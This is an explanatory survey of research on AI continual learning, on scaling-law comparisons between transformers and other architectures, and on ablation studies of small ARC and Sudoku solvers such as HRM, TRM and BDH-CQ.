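Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which gave leading models sequences of related tasks in six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names. An agent that remembers what the names mean needs fewer queries for later questions, but halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

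To separate learning from existing ability, they ran every system both with its accumulated experience and without it:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves with experience, so a system that scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, out of 1, has a gain of 25%. The highest gain, 25.4%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. Dedicated memory isn't always worse than full history: with GPT-5.4, the full history gained 20.1% and a commercial memory system called Mem0 gained 20.2%. But the more elaborate systems were rarely worth their cost. One that maintained a playbook of lessons gained 8.6% at more than three times the price of keeping the full history in context.

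This supports long context over special memory software, but a gain of about a quarter leaves plenty of room for improvement. Agents often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback contradicted them. The sequences were only tens of tasks long, which favours systems that keep everything. Asawa and colleagues also tested no systems that updated their weights.

Agents that learn through notes instead of weight changes can also forget. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept the weights of Gemini 3.6 Flash frozen and tested three methods of improving its prompt, notes or software over a changing stream of tasks. At first, the agent had to ask users for missing details. Later, users supplied all the details, and unnecessary questions counted against it. A method that rewrites a shared section of the prompt raised accuracy on the first kind of task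 by 15.5 points, then lost 13 of them while adapting to the second. Another method, which retrieved the most similar past lesson, gained 12.5 points and then lost 8, because the two kinds of request looked alike but called for opposite behaviour.

Freezing the weights doesn't stop new learning from damaging old learning, because changing a shared prompt for one task can affect all the others, just as changing shared weights can. Separate notes avoid this only if the system can tell which note applies.

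### The closest comparison so far

Lenton and colleagues came closest to directly comparing learning in notes with learning in weights. Their stream of tasks uses 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1, and each rule returns eight times with a new grid, often after a long gap. The system can request a demonstration or submit an answer. It is penalized 1 point for each demonstration and each wrong answer, and 16 points for failing the task. At the end, the researchers freeze the system and test it on new grids for the 25 rules and on 100 tasks with rules it hasn't seen.

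They compare its spending U with U₀, the spending of the same system when they wipe its memory before every task:

saving = (U₀ − U) / U₀

A saving of 0 means experience didn't help, and 1 means the system no longer needed any feedback. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba. In two rows, a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, acted as its teacher.

| What the system kept | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
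|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| The teacher's notes, with expert instructions for both models | 0.34 | None measurable |
| Every demonstration it had paid for | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| A tested program for each rule | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Changes to its weights, taught by the stronger model | 0.57 | 0.29 |

For familiar rules, written memory in a suitable form worked at least as well as changed weights. When notes worked badly, the harness was often the cause. When GLM-5.3 Flash played by itself, it recorded a rule for every task, but the harness showed it only six entries, selected without information about which task was next. Those entries included the right rule on 40 of 154 occasions. After the researchers told the model to write, test, save and reuse programs, its saving on familiar rules rose to 0.74.

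Only the changed weights helped measurably with new rules. None of the note-writing systems produced a measurable saving, although notes could have helped in principle. The generators behind the 25 rules share a library of 160 basic operations, and an agent could have recorded the useful ones.

The untrained Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new tasks with the harness, compared with 31 in a simpler set-up, so some of the 0.29 gain came from learning to use the harness. But the trained version solved 47 to 52, more than the untrained model did in either set-up or with expert instructions, so it probably learned something about the puzzles too.

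A bigger limitation is that the system learned by imitating a stronger model. Between rounds, Qwen trained on the replies GLM-5.3 Flash would have given in the same situations, and GLM had expert instructions that Qwen didn't. The researchers' attempts to train Qwen without this teacher failed. The result therefore shows that a short stream of corrections can change a model's weights in ways that carry over to new tasks, but not that the model can learn like this from its own successes and mistakes, which is what Sutton asks for. The experiment also used a small model and one fixed stream of the easiest ARC tasks.

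The note-writing and weight-changing versions of Qwen used the same network, apart from a small adapter. If the advantage holds up, it will be evidence that a new way of learning can help without a new architecture.

### A test of notes against weights

A better test would give two copies of a capable model the same stream of new tasks, the same feedback, the same access to any teacher, and the same amount of computing, including what is used for training. One copy could write notes but not change its weights, while the other could change its weights but would start each task without notes. A third copy, with its memory wiped before every task, would show what the model could do without experience.

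The tasks should require the system to act and find out what happens, which would meet Kosowski's objection. The stream should also be too long to fit in the context, since otherwise the simplest solution is to keep everything in it.

| Measurement | How to take it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Learning curve | Record the cost and success rate each time a task returns | How quickly each system turns experience into skill |
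| Transfer | Give both systems new tasks that share parts with old ones | Whether they learned something more general than the answers |
| Retention | Retest early tasks and unrelated skills, such as translation | How much the new learning damaged |
| Removal | Delete the notes from one system and undo the weight changes in the other | Where each system keeps its new skills |

Removing the notes should return the frozen copy to its starting level. If it doesn't, some experience is still reaching it by another route, such as a hidden cache in the harness. A skill that depends on notes can still be real and useful, so losing it when the notes are removed doesn't count against the system if the notes are always available in practice.

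The removal test is more informative for systems that use both methods. *CoReMem* (2026) trained adapters to help coding agents use their memory. With no memory in context, the 27-billion-parameter model still solved 4.5 percentage points more of a standard set of software problems with its adapter than without it, and the 9-billion-parameter model solved 6.4 points more. So part of the improvement was in the weights. However, the problems were close to what the agents had trained on, and a retention test would also need to cover less closely related skills.

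If the notes do equally well on all four measurements, frozen weights are not much of an obstacle. If updating the weights gives better transfer without much forgetting, the critics are right that AGI may need weights that keep changing after training. To find out whether it also needs a new architecture, researchers would have to compare a model with built-in memory, such as Titans, to a conventional transformer of the same size that updates an adapter on the same budget.

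## What would a better architecture look like in a controlled comparison?

To compare two architectures fairly, researchers give both the same training data and computation, and put equal effort into finding good training settings for each. If one model still does better, its architecture is the most likely reason. But a win at one size is weak evidence about AGI, because companies train their leading models with many thousands of times more computation than most researchers can use in an experiment. Researchers therefore train each design at several sizes and compare how quickly errors shrink as the models grow.

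### Constant advantages and steeper slopes

The usual measure of error is the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The value of −ln p is about 0.7 when p is one half and 3.0 when p is one in twenty. Training computation, C, is the number of additions and multiplications, or floating-point operations (FLOPs), used in training. For a transformer, this is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so training a model with 7 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs.

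Over a wide range of sizes, the loss follows a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A C^(−α)

E is a floor, the surprise that remains because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the height of the curve above that floor, and the exponent α sets how steeply it falls. With α = 0.05, halving the distance to the floor takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation.

If a new architecture has a lower A but the same α, it reaches any given loss with a constant fraction of the old design's computation. At α = 0.05, an A only 3.4% lower halves the computation needed. If its α is larger, its curve is steeper and the saving grows with the budget.

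In a 2026 debate staged by Pathway, Łukasz Kaiser argued that a new architecture may start out 50 times slower than the transformer but must show a better scaling curve. Ideally, the evidence should come from a private holdout, meaning test problems kept from developers and out of training data.

How long would such a challenger take to catch up? Suppose that both designs have the same E and that, at a starting budget C₀, the challenger only reaches the loss that the transformer reaches with C₀/50. The challenger is then 50^α times as far from the floor. If the budget grows by a factor g, the transformer's distance shrinks by g^α and the challenger's by g^α′. They draw level when

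g^(α′ − α) = 50^α, or g = 50^(α/(α′ − α))

The table uses α = 0.05 for the transformer. The last column uses an estimate, cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year.

| Challenger's exponent α′ | Growth in computation before it catches up | Years at 4.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
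| 0.05 | Never catches up | Never |
| 0.055 | About 10¹⁷ | 28 |
| 0.06 | About 310 million | 14 |
| 0.075 | 2,500 | 5.5 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 2.8 |

These exponents are illustrative. If "50 times slower" means that the challenger needs 50C₀ to match the transformer's loss at C₀, every growth factor is another 50 times larger. A slightly steeper curve is of little use to a design that starts far behind, and it is hard to detect. Over a hundredfold increase in computation, the distance to the floor falls by 21% with an exponent of 0.05 and by 24% with 0.06.

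### How the transformer did against its predecessors

Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in their 2020 paper on scaling laws that transformers improved faster than LSTMs as both gained parameters. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), Chen, Vegesna and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's better use of long contexts.

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much more computation an LSTM needs than a transformer to reach the same loss. They trained models of both kinds, with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on the same web text with the same tokeniser. They tuned the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, separately for each design. Loss above the floor fell as a power of computation, with a fitted exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation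 as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it.

So the transformer had the steeper slope that Kaiser asks for, and it doesn't seem to have needed his fiftyfold allowance. The two fitted curves cross at around 10¹³ FLOPs, far below the 10¹⁶ where the fits begin, so the transformer was ahead at every budget tested. With the same exponents and a fiftyfold handicap, it would have needed about 24,000 times more computation to catch up.

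By contrast, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089 when Gundlach and colleagues reversed four later improvements to the transformer, including changes to the position signal and the learning-rate schedule. They estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the progress in training efficiency up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. This contradicts Genewein and colleagues, who attributed a minor share of progress to such breakthroughs.

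*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also found a smaller role for the transformer. It analysed 230 published models instead of training new ones, and estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, or 20% of the total saving on a logarithmic scale. The disagreement may come partly from using a single number for a gap that widens with scale. But the larger estimate depends on extrapolating from tiny models to compute budgets about 100,000 times larger.

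Many other designs have done well at small sizes and then fallen behind as models grew. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models from ten families, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The plain transformer improved fastest with size, though it didn't have the lowest loss at every size. Performer, an early form of linear attention, reduced its error by only 2.7% between its base and large versions, compared with 8.4% for the transformer. However, every family trained for the same number of steps with a recipe close to that of T5, an earlier Google transformer, and this may have favoured the plain design.

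### The best recent comparisons

Newer forms of linear attention do much better than Performer, especially in hybrids. The closest large-scale comparison uses Olmo Hybrid, which Merrill and colleagues built from Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters. They replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers and kept most of the training the same. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, with 49% fewer.

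To find out what kind of advantage this was, they also trained seven sizes of each design, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on five amounts of text. They fitted a law with separate terms for parameters N and tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The exponents of the hybrid and the transformer were statistically indistinguishable. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, a difference too large to be chance. All else equal, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many training tokens to reach the same loss, since (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8. With indistinguishable exponents, this advantage looks constant across scales. Merrill and colleagues project that the token saving will grow from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion, but that growth comes from differences in the other coefficients, which their data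 could not establish.

Some of the hybrid's other gains have more than one cause. On a test with contexts of 64,000 tokens, it scored 85.0 to Olmo 3's 70.9, but it also used a different method of adapting to long contexts. With Olmo 3's method it scored 76.9, so the architecture accounts for about 6 of the 14 points, and the other 8 came from the method.

A design can also do without attention entirely. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modernised recurrent network, in 672 training runs of models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget. They counted all the operations because the usual estimate, 6 × parameters × tokens, leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another, where the two designs differ most.

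*Every Attention Matters* (2025) likewise found that hybrids had lower loss than pure attention at equal computation. But *Complex KDA* (2026) reports that the advantage of recurrent and hybrid models declined when small models were trained on far more text than is optimal for their size. Companies often train small models this way to make them cheap to run. The fitted exponents didn't clearly show the decline, so a scaling curve may not show it.

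The best recent evidence for a steeper scaling slope comes from modified transformers. Chen and colleagues trained models that gain layers partway through training, and tuned each design separately. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much computation as a growing model to reach the same loss. The ratio rose to 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and they project 2.7 at 10²⁵. A smaller change, which rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back an earlier signal, also improved the scaling exponent without adding layers during training.

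These slopes are only slightly steeper. If the saving rises from 1.8-fold to 2.7-fold while the budget grows more than 8,000-fold, a design with the same exponents and a fiftyfold handicap would need over 10³⁰ times more computation to catch up. Chen and colleagues also report that their largest growing model used roughly one-twentieth of the computation to match a 2020 version of GPT-3 on a set of language tests. Since the advantage over their own standard transformer was 1.8-fold, most of that twentyfold saving must come from other differences, such as better data and training methods.

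A new architecture has to beat the best current transformer, and transformers keep improving. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) changed how information passes between a transformer's layers and reached the same loss with 1.58 times less computation on average across four model sizes. That saving is about as large as Olmo Hybrid's on web text.

### What can distort the curves

Unequal tuning can create an advantage where there is none. Developers of LSTMs used to rely on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. One of Gundlach and colleagues' small LSTMs had a loss of 6.5 with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it. On their fitted LSTM curve, lowering the loss that much takes about eight times the computation, as much as the smaller of the two gaps they measured between LSTMs and transformers. They left dropout out of their comparison, but warn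 that better settings might still narrow the gap.

Searching for the best settings for each design separately, with the same budget, is fairer than using the same settings for both, because shared settings may suit one design better. For example, Beck and colleagues trained their transformers with a recipe developed for xLSTM, and some of these researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM.

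Different tokenisers can also make a comparison misleading, because loss is usually averaged per token. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.4 with tokens of four characters, and another has a loss of 2.1 with tokens of three. The first has a higher loss per token but a lower loss per character, at 0.6 compared with 0.7. Tokenisers and data also affect the slope. Gundlach and colleagues note that a well-known earlier study of transformers, which used a different tokeniser and different data, found an exponent of 0.154, compared with their 0.093. That difference is more than twice the one they measured between transformers and LSTMs, so exponents from separate papers are weak evidence about architecture.

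Even with identical data, the order of the text can make one training run do slightly better than another by chance. Researchers can reduce this error by giving both designs the text in the same order and repeating the comparison with several orders. This matters most when the difference between the designs is small.

Small errors in a slope grow quickly when researchers extend the curve. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training was 3,360 times more efficient in 2023 than with LSTMs. A 25% change in the difference between the two exponents could put that estimate anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Merrill and colleagues checked their curves against much larger models, and their prediction for Olmo 3 was off by only 0.28% at 7 billion parameters and 1.69% at 32 billion. But the error at 32 billion is about 0.03 in loss, as large as the final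 difference between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters.

Finally, two architectures can use the same amount of computation and take different amounts of time to train. Graphics processors are very good at multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a transformer does. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better. Comparing architectures at equal FLOPs removes some of this bias, which remains in comparisons at equal hours or dollars. The bias affects some new architectures less than others, and Olmo Hybrid, for example, trained about as fast as Olmo 3.

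Kaiser's standard makes sense as a correction for the hardware lottery. He forgives a constant handicap because new chips or software could remove it, but they are unlikely to fix a poor slope. The lottery still makes the slope harder to demonstrate. Developers usually increase model size and data together, so a design that runs 50 times slower can be only about a seventh as large if it is trained on the same machines for the same time. Its developers would have to measure the slope on small models and extrapolate further. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse at small scale and would win only at large scale, but few laboratories would fund the runs needed to find out.

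### A new ability or a cheaper one?

If two designs have the same loss floor, E, each can reach any loss above it with enough computation. A scaling law fitted with a shared E can therefore only show that one design needs less computation than the other. Evidence of a real inability in the old design would be a higher floor, or a task on which it makes no progress however much computation developers add. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted the floor separately for LSTMs and transformers, they got about 1.9 for both, but their models were too small to get near that loss, so they could have missed a difference.

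xLSTM seems to reach the same performance as a transformer with less compute. At the best model size for each compute budget, xLSTM and the transformer had nearly the same loss for a given number of parameters. Recurrence takes less compute than attention, so the same budget can train a larger xLSTM, and Beck and colleagues suggest that this explains its advantage.

But models with similar losses can have quite different abilities. Tay and colleagues tested their models on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after further training on such tasks. The table shows four of the models. The Funnel Transformer shortens the sequence as it passes through the layers, and the MLP-Mixer replaces attention with a simpler way of mixing tokens.

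| Model | Loss | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base | 1.75 | 74.0 |
| Transformer, large | 1.61 | 78.3 |
| Funnel Transformer, XL | 1.61 | 68.0 |
| MLP-Mixer, large | 1.73 | 47.8 |

The MLP-Mixer predicts text slightly better than the base transformer but scores 26 points lower on the tasks. Loss can also fail to reveal differences in exact recall. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) found that, for the same computation, models without standard attention predicted text better than transformers but were worse at retrieving information from the context. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared 72 models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Increasing the proportion of full attention layers made little difference to language modelling but significantly improved recall.

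Loss is an average, which helps explain these results. If one token in a thousand requires exact recall and the loss on those tokens rises by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.005. Averaging can hide a new ability in the same way. Merrill and colleagues trained small models on a task that combines following a series of updates with looking up an item earlier in the text. The hybrid stayed nearly perfect as the problems grew, while the transformer and the purely recurrent model both got worse. When they restricted Gated DeltaNet's β to its usual range, the hybrid's accuracy on the longest problems fell to 57%. Because this ablation changes only one property of the architecture, it is much better evidence of a cause than a difference in average loss.

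They also suggest how such abilities could affect the scaling curve. If predicting text depends on many separate skills, an architecture that can acquire more of them will learn more from each token. Their theory predicts a lower B but the same exponents, which is what they found. If they are right, even a constant advantage can come from new abilities, so a design could fail Kaiser's test and still do something that transformers of a similar size can't do in one pass.

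A transformer can also follow updates by writing down each step, but this takes more computation. Researchers could test whether a hybrid's advantage is only efficiency by plotting accuracy on the task against total computation, including the written steps. If the transformer's accuracy keeps rising with more computation, the hybrid is a more efficient way to get the same ability. If the transformer stays near chance at every feasible amount of computation, the hybrid can do something that the transformer can't do in practice.

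## When a small new model does well, is the architecture the cause?

Comparing architectures by training two large language models in the same way is expensive, so people who propose a new architecture often test it on puzzles instead. A small model solves Sudokus, mazes or ARC tasks that language models thousands of times its size fail. But the small model usually differs from the large ones in training data and training method as well as architecture. To separate these causes, researchers can run a substitution test, in which they replace the new component with a conventional one of the same size, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the score falls.

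### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

The best-documented case is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that HRM scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with only 27 million parameters and no pretraining on text. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger reasoning model, scored 34.5%.

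HRM has two recurrent modules, which its designers modelled on the different speeds of brain regions. A fast module, L, works out details, and a slow module, H, guides it. Each keeps its own state z and updates it from the other's state and the encoded puzzle x:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) after every T steps

In the experiments, L updated twice and H once in each cycle, and each pass ran two cycles, for six updates in total. Both modules are four-layer transformers, so HRM is a recurrent arrangement of transformers.

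An outer loop then reruns the whole model up to 16 times, each time starting from the last pass's final states. During training, the model receives a correction after every pass, so it learns to improve a half-finished answer. An extra output learns when to stop. With four layers per update, six updates per pass and up to 16 passes, the model can run 384 layers of computation with only eight layers of weights.

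HRM trained on the demonstration pairs from 960 tasks, including the 400 evaluation tasks, but not on the test answers. Rotations, flips and colour swaps turned each task into up to 1,000 variants, and each variant had an identifier with its own learned vector. At answer time, HRM solved the variants of a test grid, reversed the changes, and submitted the two most common answers.

When HRM answers a task, its input is a grid and a task identifier, without the task's demonstrations. It must have learned during training which rule belongs to that identifier, so it can't attempt a new task until someone trains it on that task's demonstrations.

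### What happened when ARC Prize swapped in a transformer

The ARC Prize Foundation investigated these results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* in August 2025. On semi-private tasks, which are not available online, HRM solved 32% of ARC-AGI-1, at $1.48 per task including training, and 2% of ARC-AGI-2. The drop from about 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks was larger than usual, but an overfitted model would probably have done much worse.

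The foundation then changed one part of the system at a time and measured the effect on the public tasks.

| Change | Result | Where the credit goes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace both modules with a transformer of equal size | Within about 5 points of HRM | Mostly to parts other than the two-speed design |
| Allow more passes through the outer loop | 13 points more with two passes than with one, and double the score with eight | The outer loop |
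| Train with up to 16 passes but answer with one | Over 15 points more than after training with one pass | Training in the loop, more than extra computation at answer time |
| Make fewer variants of each task | Close to the best score with 300 variants, and within 4% of it with 30 | Augmentation, but far less than HRM used |
| Train only on the 400 evaluation tasks' demonstrations | 31% instead of 41% | Training on the tasks in the test |

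Even the advantage of up to 5 points may not come from the two-speed design. HRM used more computation than the transformer, and nobody had tuned the training settings for the transformer. The two did equally well with a single pass.

Wang and colleagues reported that HRM more than doubled a transformer's ARC score. HRM differed from the transformer in both its modules and its adaptive loop, so the comparison couldn't show which was responsible. When ARC Prize put the transformer inside the same loop, most of the difference in scores disappeared.

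The result in the final row of the table isn't cheating, because the demonstrations are part of each puzzle and any solver may use them. HRM had to work out a rule from them without seeing the test answers. ARC Prize compares the method to test-time training, with gradient descent writing a small program for each task into the weights. But o3-mini-high was given the demonstrations in its prompt and didn't train on them, so the two models differ in procedure as well as architecture.

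### Sudoku gives recurrence more credit

ARC Prize's experiments don't cover Sudoku, where a hard puzzle can require a long series of dependent steps. Wang and colleagues assembled a set called Sudoku-Extreme, on which a fast conventional solver, tdoku, needs an average of 22 guesses per puzzle. The language models they tested solved none. HRM solved 55% after training on 1,000 puzzles. (The "near-perfect" accuracy that the paper also reports is for a version with 3.8 million training puzzles.)

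HRM trained on more data than "1,000 puzzles" suggests. Its training included versions of the puzzles with the digits relabelled, and relabelling alone can turn one Sudoku into 9!, or 362,880, equivalent ones. Even so, a conventional eight-layer transformer of the same size failed completely with the 1,000 puzzles and reached only 16.9% with the larger set. This comparison is better evidence for HRM's design than the one with language models, which had no special training in Sudoku.

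The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) probably does well because of its recurrence rather than its two speeds. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared HRM with four other networks on grid puzzles. Two recurrent versions of the transformer steadily corrected their answers over 16 steps, as HRM did, while a plain transformer stayed above 30 wrong cells. This fits the theoretical limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass.

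Wang and colleagues also found that extra passes at answer time helped a lot on Sudoku but very little on ARC, where most solutions need only a few transformations. So HRM may succeed on different kinds of puzzles for different reasons.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, removed most of what made HRM distinctive. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), from a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, has one network of two layers instead of two networks of four. It also drops the brain analogy. HRM's slow state turns out to be simply the current answer, y, and the fast state is working memory, z. TRM updates them in turn:

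z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z), once

TRM runs this sequence three times per pass and keeps HRM's outer loop of up to 16 passes. It scored 87% on Sudoku-Extreme, compared with HRM's 55%, and 85% on 30-by-30 mazes, compared with HRM's 75%. On the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks it scored 45%, compared with HRM's 40%, and on ARC-AGI-2 it scored 8%, compared with HRM's 5%.

Jolicoeur-Martineau also restored or altered individual parts to see which of them mattered for Sudoku.

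| Version | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks | 82.4% |
| Four layers and fewer updates | 79.5% |
| Self-attention included | 74.7% |
| Two rounds of two z updates per pass | 73.7% |
| HRM's shortened training calculation | 56.5% |
| HRM itself | 55.0% |

The last change to TRM has by far the largest effect, and it alters the training procedure while leaving the architecture the same. To save memory, HRM's training traces an error back through only the final update of each module. A theorem justifies this if the states have settled, but Jolicoeur-Martineau shows that this is unlikely after so few updates. TRM traces the error through a full sequence of seven updates. Going back to HRM's shortcut lowers TRM's score by 31 points, which is almost its whole lead.

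Removing self-attention also raised the score by about 13 points, which is a real effect of architecture. But the effect may be specific to Sudoku, where the grid always has 81 cells and the relations between them never change. The ARC version of TRM still uses self-attention, in two transformer layers.

*Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an even smaller model, with 2 million parameters, that treats symbols such as digits or colours as interchangeable by design instead of learning this from relabelled examples. It keeps the transformer layers, the learned identifiers for ARC tasks and up to 16 corrected passes. Across the three models, the number of parameters fell by more than 90% and the two-speed hierarchy disappeared, but all three use a trained loop.

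Refinement loops can also run outside the network. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, calls the refinement loop the defining theme of the 2025 contest. It describes such loops in evolutionary program search and in software around commercial models, as well as in the tiny networks.

### BDH-CQ and the cheap ARC score

HRM and TRM have to train on each new ARC task. Pathway built BDH-CQ to remove that requirement by learning a task from its demonstrations without changing any weights. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-million-parameter model in Pathway's BDH family. BDH uses a form of linear attention over many artificial neurons, few of which are active at once, and stores associations in a running memory.

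BDH-CQ works in two stages. It first reads the demonstrations D₁ to D_K one at a time and updates its memory S. It then encodes the test grid x into a workspace H and revises H repeatedly before producing an answer:

S_t = U(S_(t−1), D_t)

H₀ = E(x, S_K), then H_(r+1) = F(H_r, S_K)

U, E and F are learned functions that stay fixed in use. The repeated revision is a form of latent reasoning. Engdahl and colleagues report that BDH-CQ's training included no task identifiers and none of the evaluation tasks' demonstrations. In that respect, it has a better claim than HRM to have learned each rule at test time.

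BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks (29.5%), with two attempts allowed. Each task took about 0.85 seconds on a graphics processor, or $0.0007 at a rental price of $3 an hour. GPT-5.6 Luna (Low), a cheap OpenAI model at a low reasoning setting, scored 34.2%. Pathway (2026), which announced the BDH-CQ result in August, put Luna's cost at about 11 times BDH-CQ's.

This ratio depends on which prices and cost figures are used. It was 57 until 30 July, when OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks model prices, wrote that the cut made Luna cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. BDH-CQ's cost is estimated from hardware time, whereas Luna's is the price OpenAI charges customers. Engdahl and colleagues also give a figure of $0.00265 per task for the same 118 solved tasks, which would make Luna only about three times as expensive.

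The scores may not be directly comparable either. BDH-CQ's score is from the public tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 34%. ARC Prize verifies results on semi-private tasks, on which HRM scored 9 points lower than on the public ones.

The bigger problem is that BDH-CQ is specialised for visual puzzles while the commercial models are general-purpose, as Pathway acknowledges. BDH-CQ was trained on ARC-style puzzles, some public and some private, whereas Luna has to be able to write emails and computer code with the same weights. Specialisation alone can make a solver extremely cheap. AlexNot, the program-search system with no neural network, costs about a twentieth of BDH-CQ's lower figure per task, even though it was working on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

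Live Science nevertheless attributed the low cost to the model's approach to reasoning, which it contrasted with that of transformers. No published experiment supports that yet. Engdahl and colleagues did not report training a 150-million-parameter transformer on the same puzzles, and their system also includes software that transforms inputs and ranks candidate answers. They keep the exact update rules, the dimensions and much of the training recipe secret. In August 2026, the Hugging Face page for *BDH-CQ* linked to no released model. Outsiders therefore can't rebuild the system or run the substitution test.

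Researchers from New York University and the Polish project Bielik AI, who also co-authored the paper, reproduced the 29.5% score in a black-box audit, without access to the weights. Their audit makes it more likely that the score is correct, but it can't show what caused the score.

The closest thing to an ablation is a comparison of reasoning settings. The model scored 21% with the least latent reasoning, 27% with a medium amount, and 29.5% with the most. As with HRM, repeated computation helps, and a transformer can also repeat computation.

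Engdahl and colleagues' other experiments are more informative about what the model learns. They wrote new puzzles after freezing the model, so the puzzles can't have been in its training data. In one, the model had to sort coloured bars by height after seeing demonstrations with two to four bars. It was almost perfect with five bars, but succeeded only once in 24 attempts with eight. In a separate run on eight bars, adding an eight-bar demonstration raised its score from 0 to 13 out of 24. In another puzzle, the number of markers determined how far to move an object. The model solved 12 of 40 when the demonstrations included that number and none of 120 when they didn't. BDH-CQ clearly learns something from its demonstrations, but often doesn't apply the rule to cases far beyond them.

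### A study that blames the transformer

Ingram and Merritt (2025) argue in *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* that standard transformers fail on ARC because their architecture is badly suited to certain operations, and that more data won't help. They sorted 400 ARC tasks into nine categories and used earlier research on transformers to predict how well each category would suit the architecture. For example, they expected recolouring to be easy, tracing connections to be hard, and fitting objects into a space to be harder still.

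They then adapted a transformer with 1.7 million parameters separately to each of 302 of the tasks, using 400 examples per task. On 210 tasks, it got more than 80% of the cells right but fewer than 10% of the complete grids. Ingram and Merritt call this a "compositional gap", in which the model learns the local patterns but can't combine them.

High cell accuracy is weak evidence of understanding. If a rule changes three cells in a grid of 400, a model that copies the input gets 99.25% of the cells right without solving the puzzle. Small random errors also add up, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. On a 100-cell grid with independent errors, a model needs about 97.7% accuracy per cell to get 10% of grids entirely right. The adaptation also trained only about 50,000 extra parameters, attached to the feed-forward layers. A small model with a small adapter may fail for reasons that have little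 to do with transformers in general.

Their test on ARC-AGI-2 has a simpler problem. The model failed 118 of the 120 tasks, and 68.6% of those failures were in categories they had predicted to be hard, which they took as confirmation. But 82 of the 120 tasks, or 68.3%, were in those categories, so the failures would have been distributed in almost the same way if the categories had no effect. The category labels were also unreliable, because the classifier that assigned them had an overall accuracy of 36%.

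The strongest evidence comes from another team's experiment, ViTARC, which trained a separate vision transformer for each of the 400 tasks on up to a million examples. Even with that much data, the models solved 77.7% of test cases in the category Ingram and Merritt predicted would be most suitable for transformers, and 51.9% in the two they predicted would be least suitable. But the models solved about 77% of test cases in the connection-tracing tasks, which Ingram and Merritt had also predicted would be hard. Across all 400 tasks, the correlation between predicted suitability and success was only 0.10. One object-fitting task stayed at 0% after a million examples, while another in the same category reached 86%.

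Every model in both experiments was a transformer, so neither experiment could show that another architecture would have done better. The tasks with low scores might be hard for any network. Ingram and Merritt propose a suitable substitution test. They predict that a transformer with learned iteration will beat a fixed-depth one by more than 20 points on iterative tasks, and say that a gain below 10 points would count against them. If they are right, fixed-depth transformers do poorly on those tasks because they lack a loop. The results with HRM and recurrent transformers make some gain likely.

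### Reading scores from specialised models

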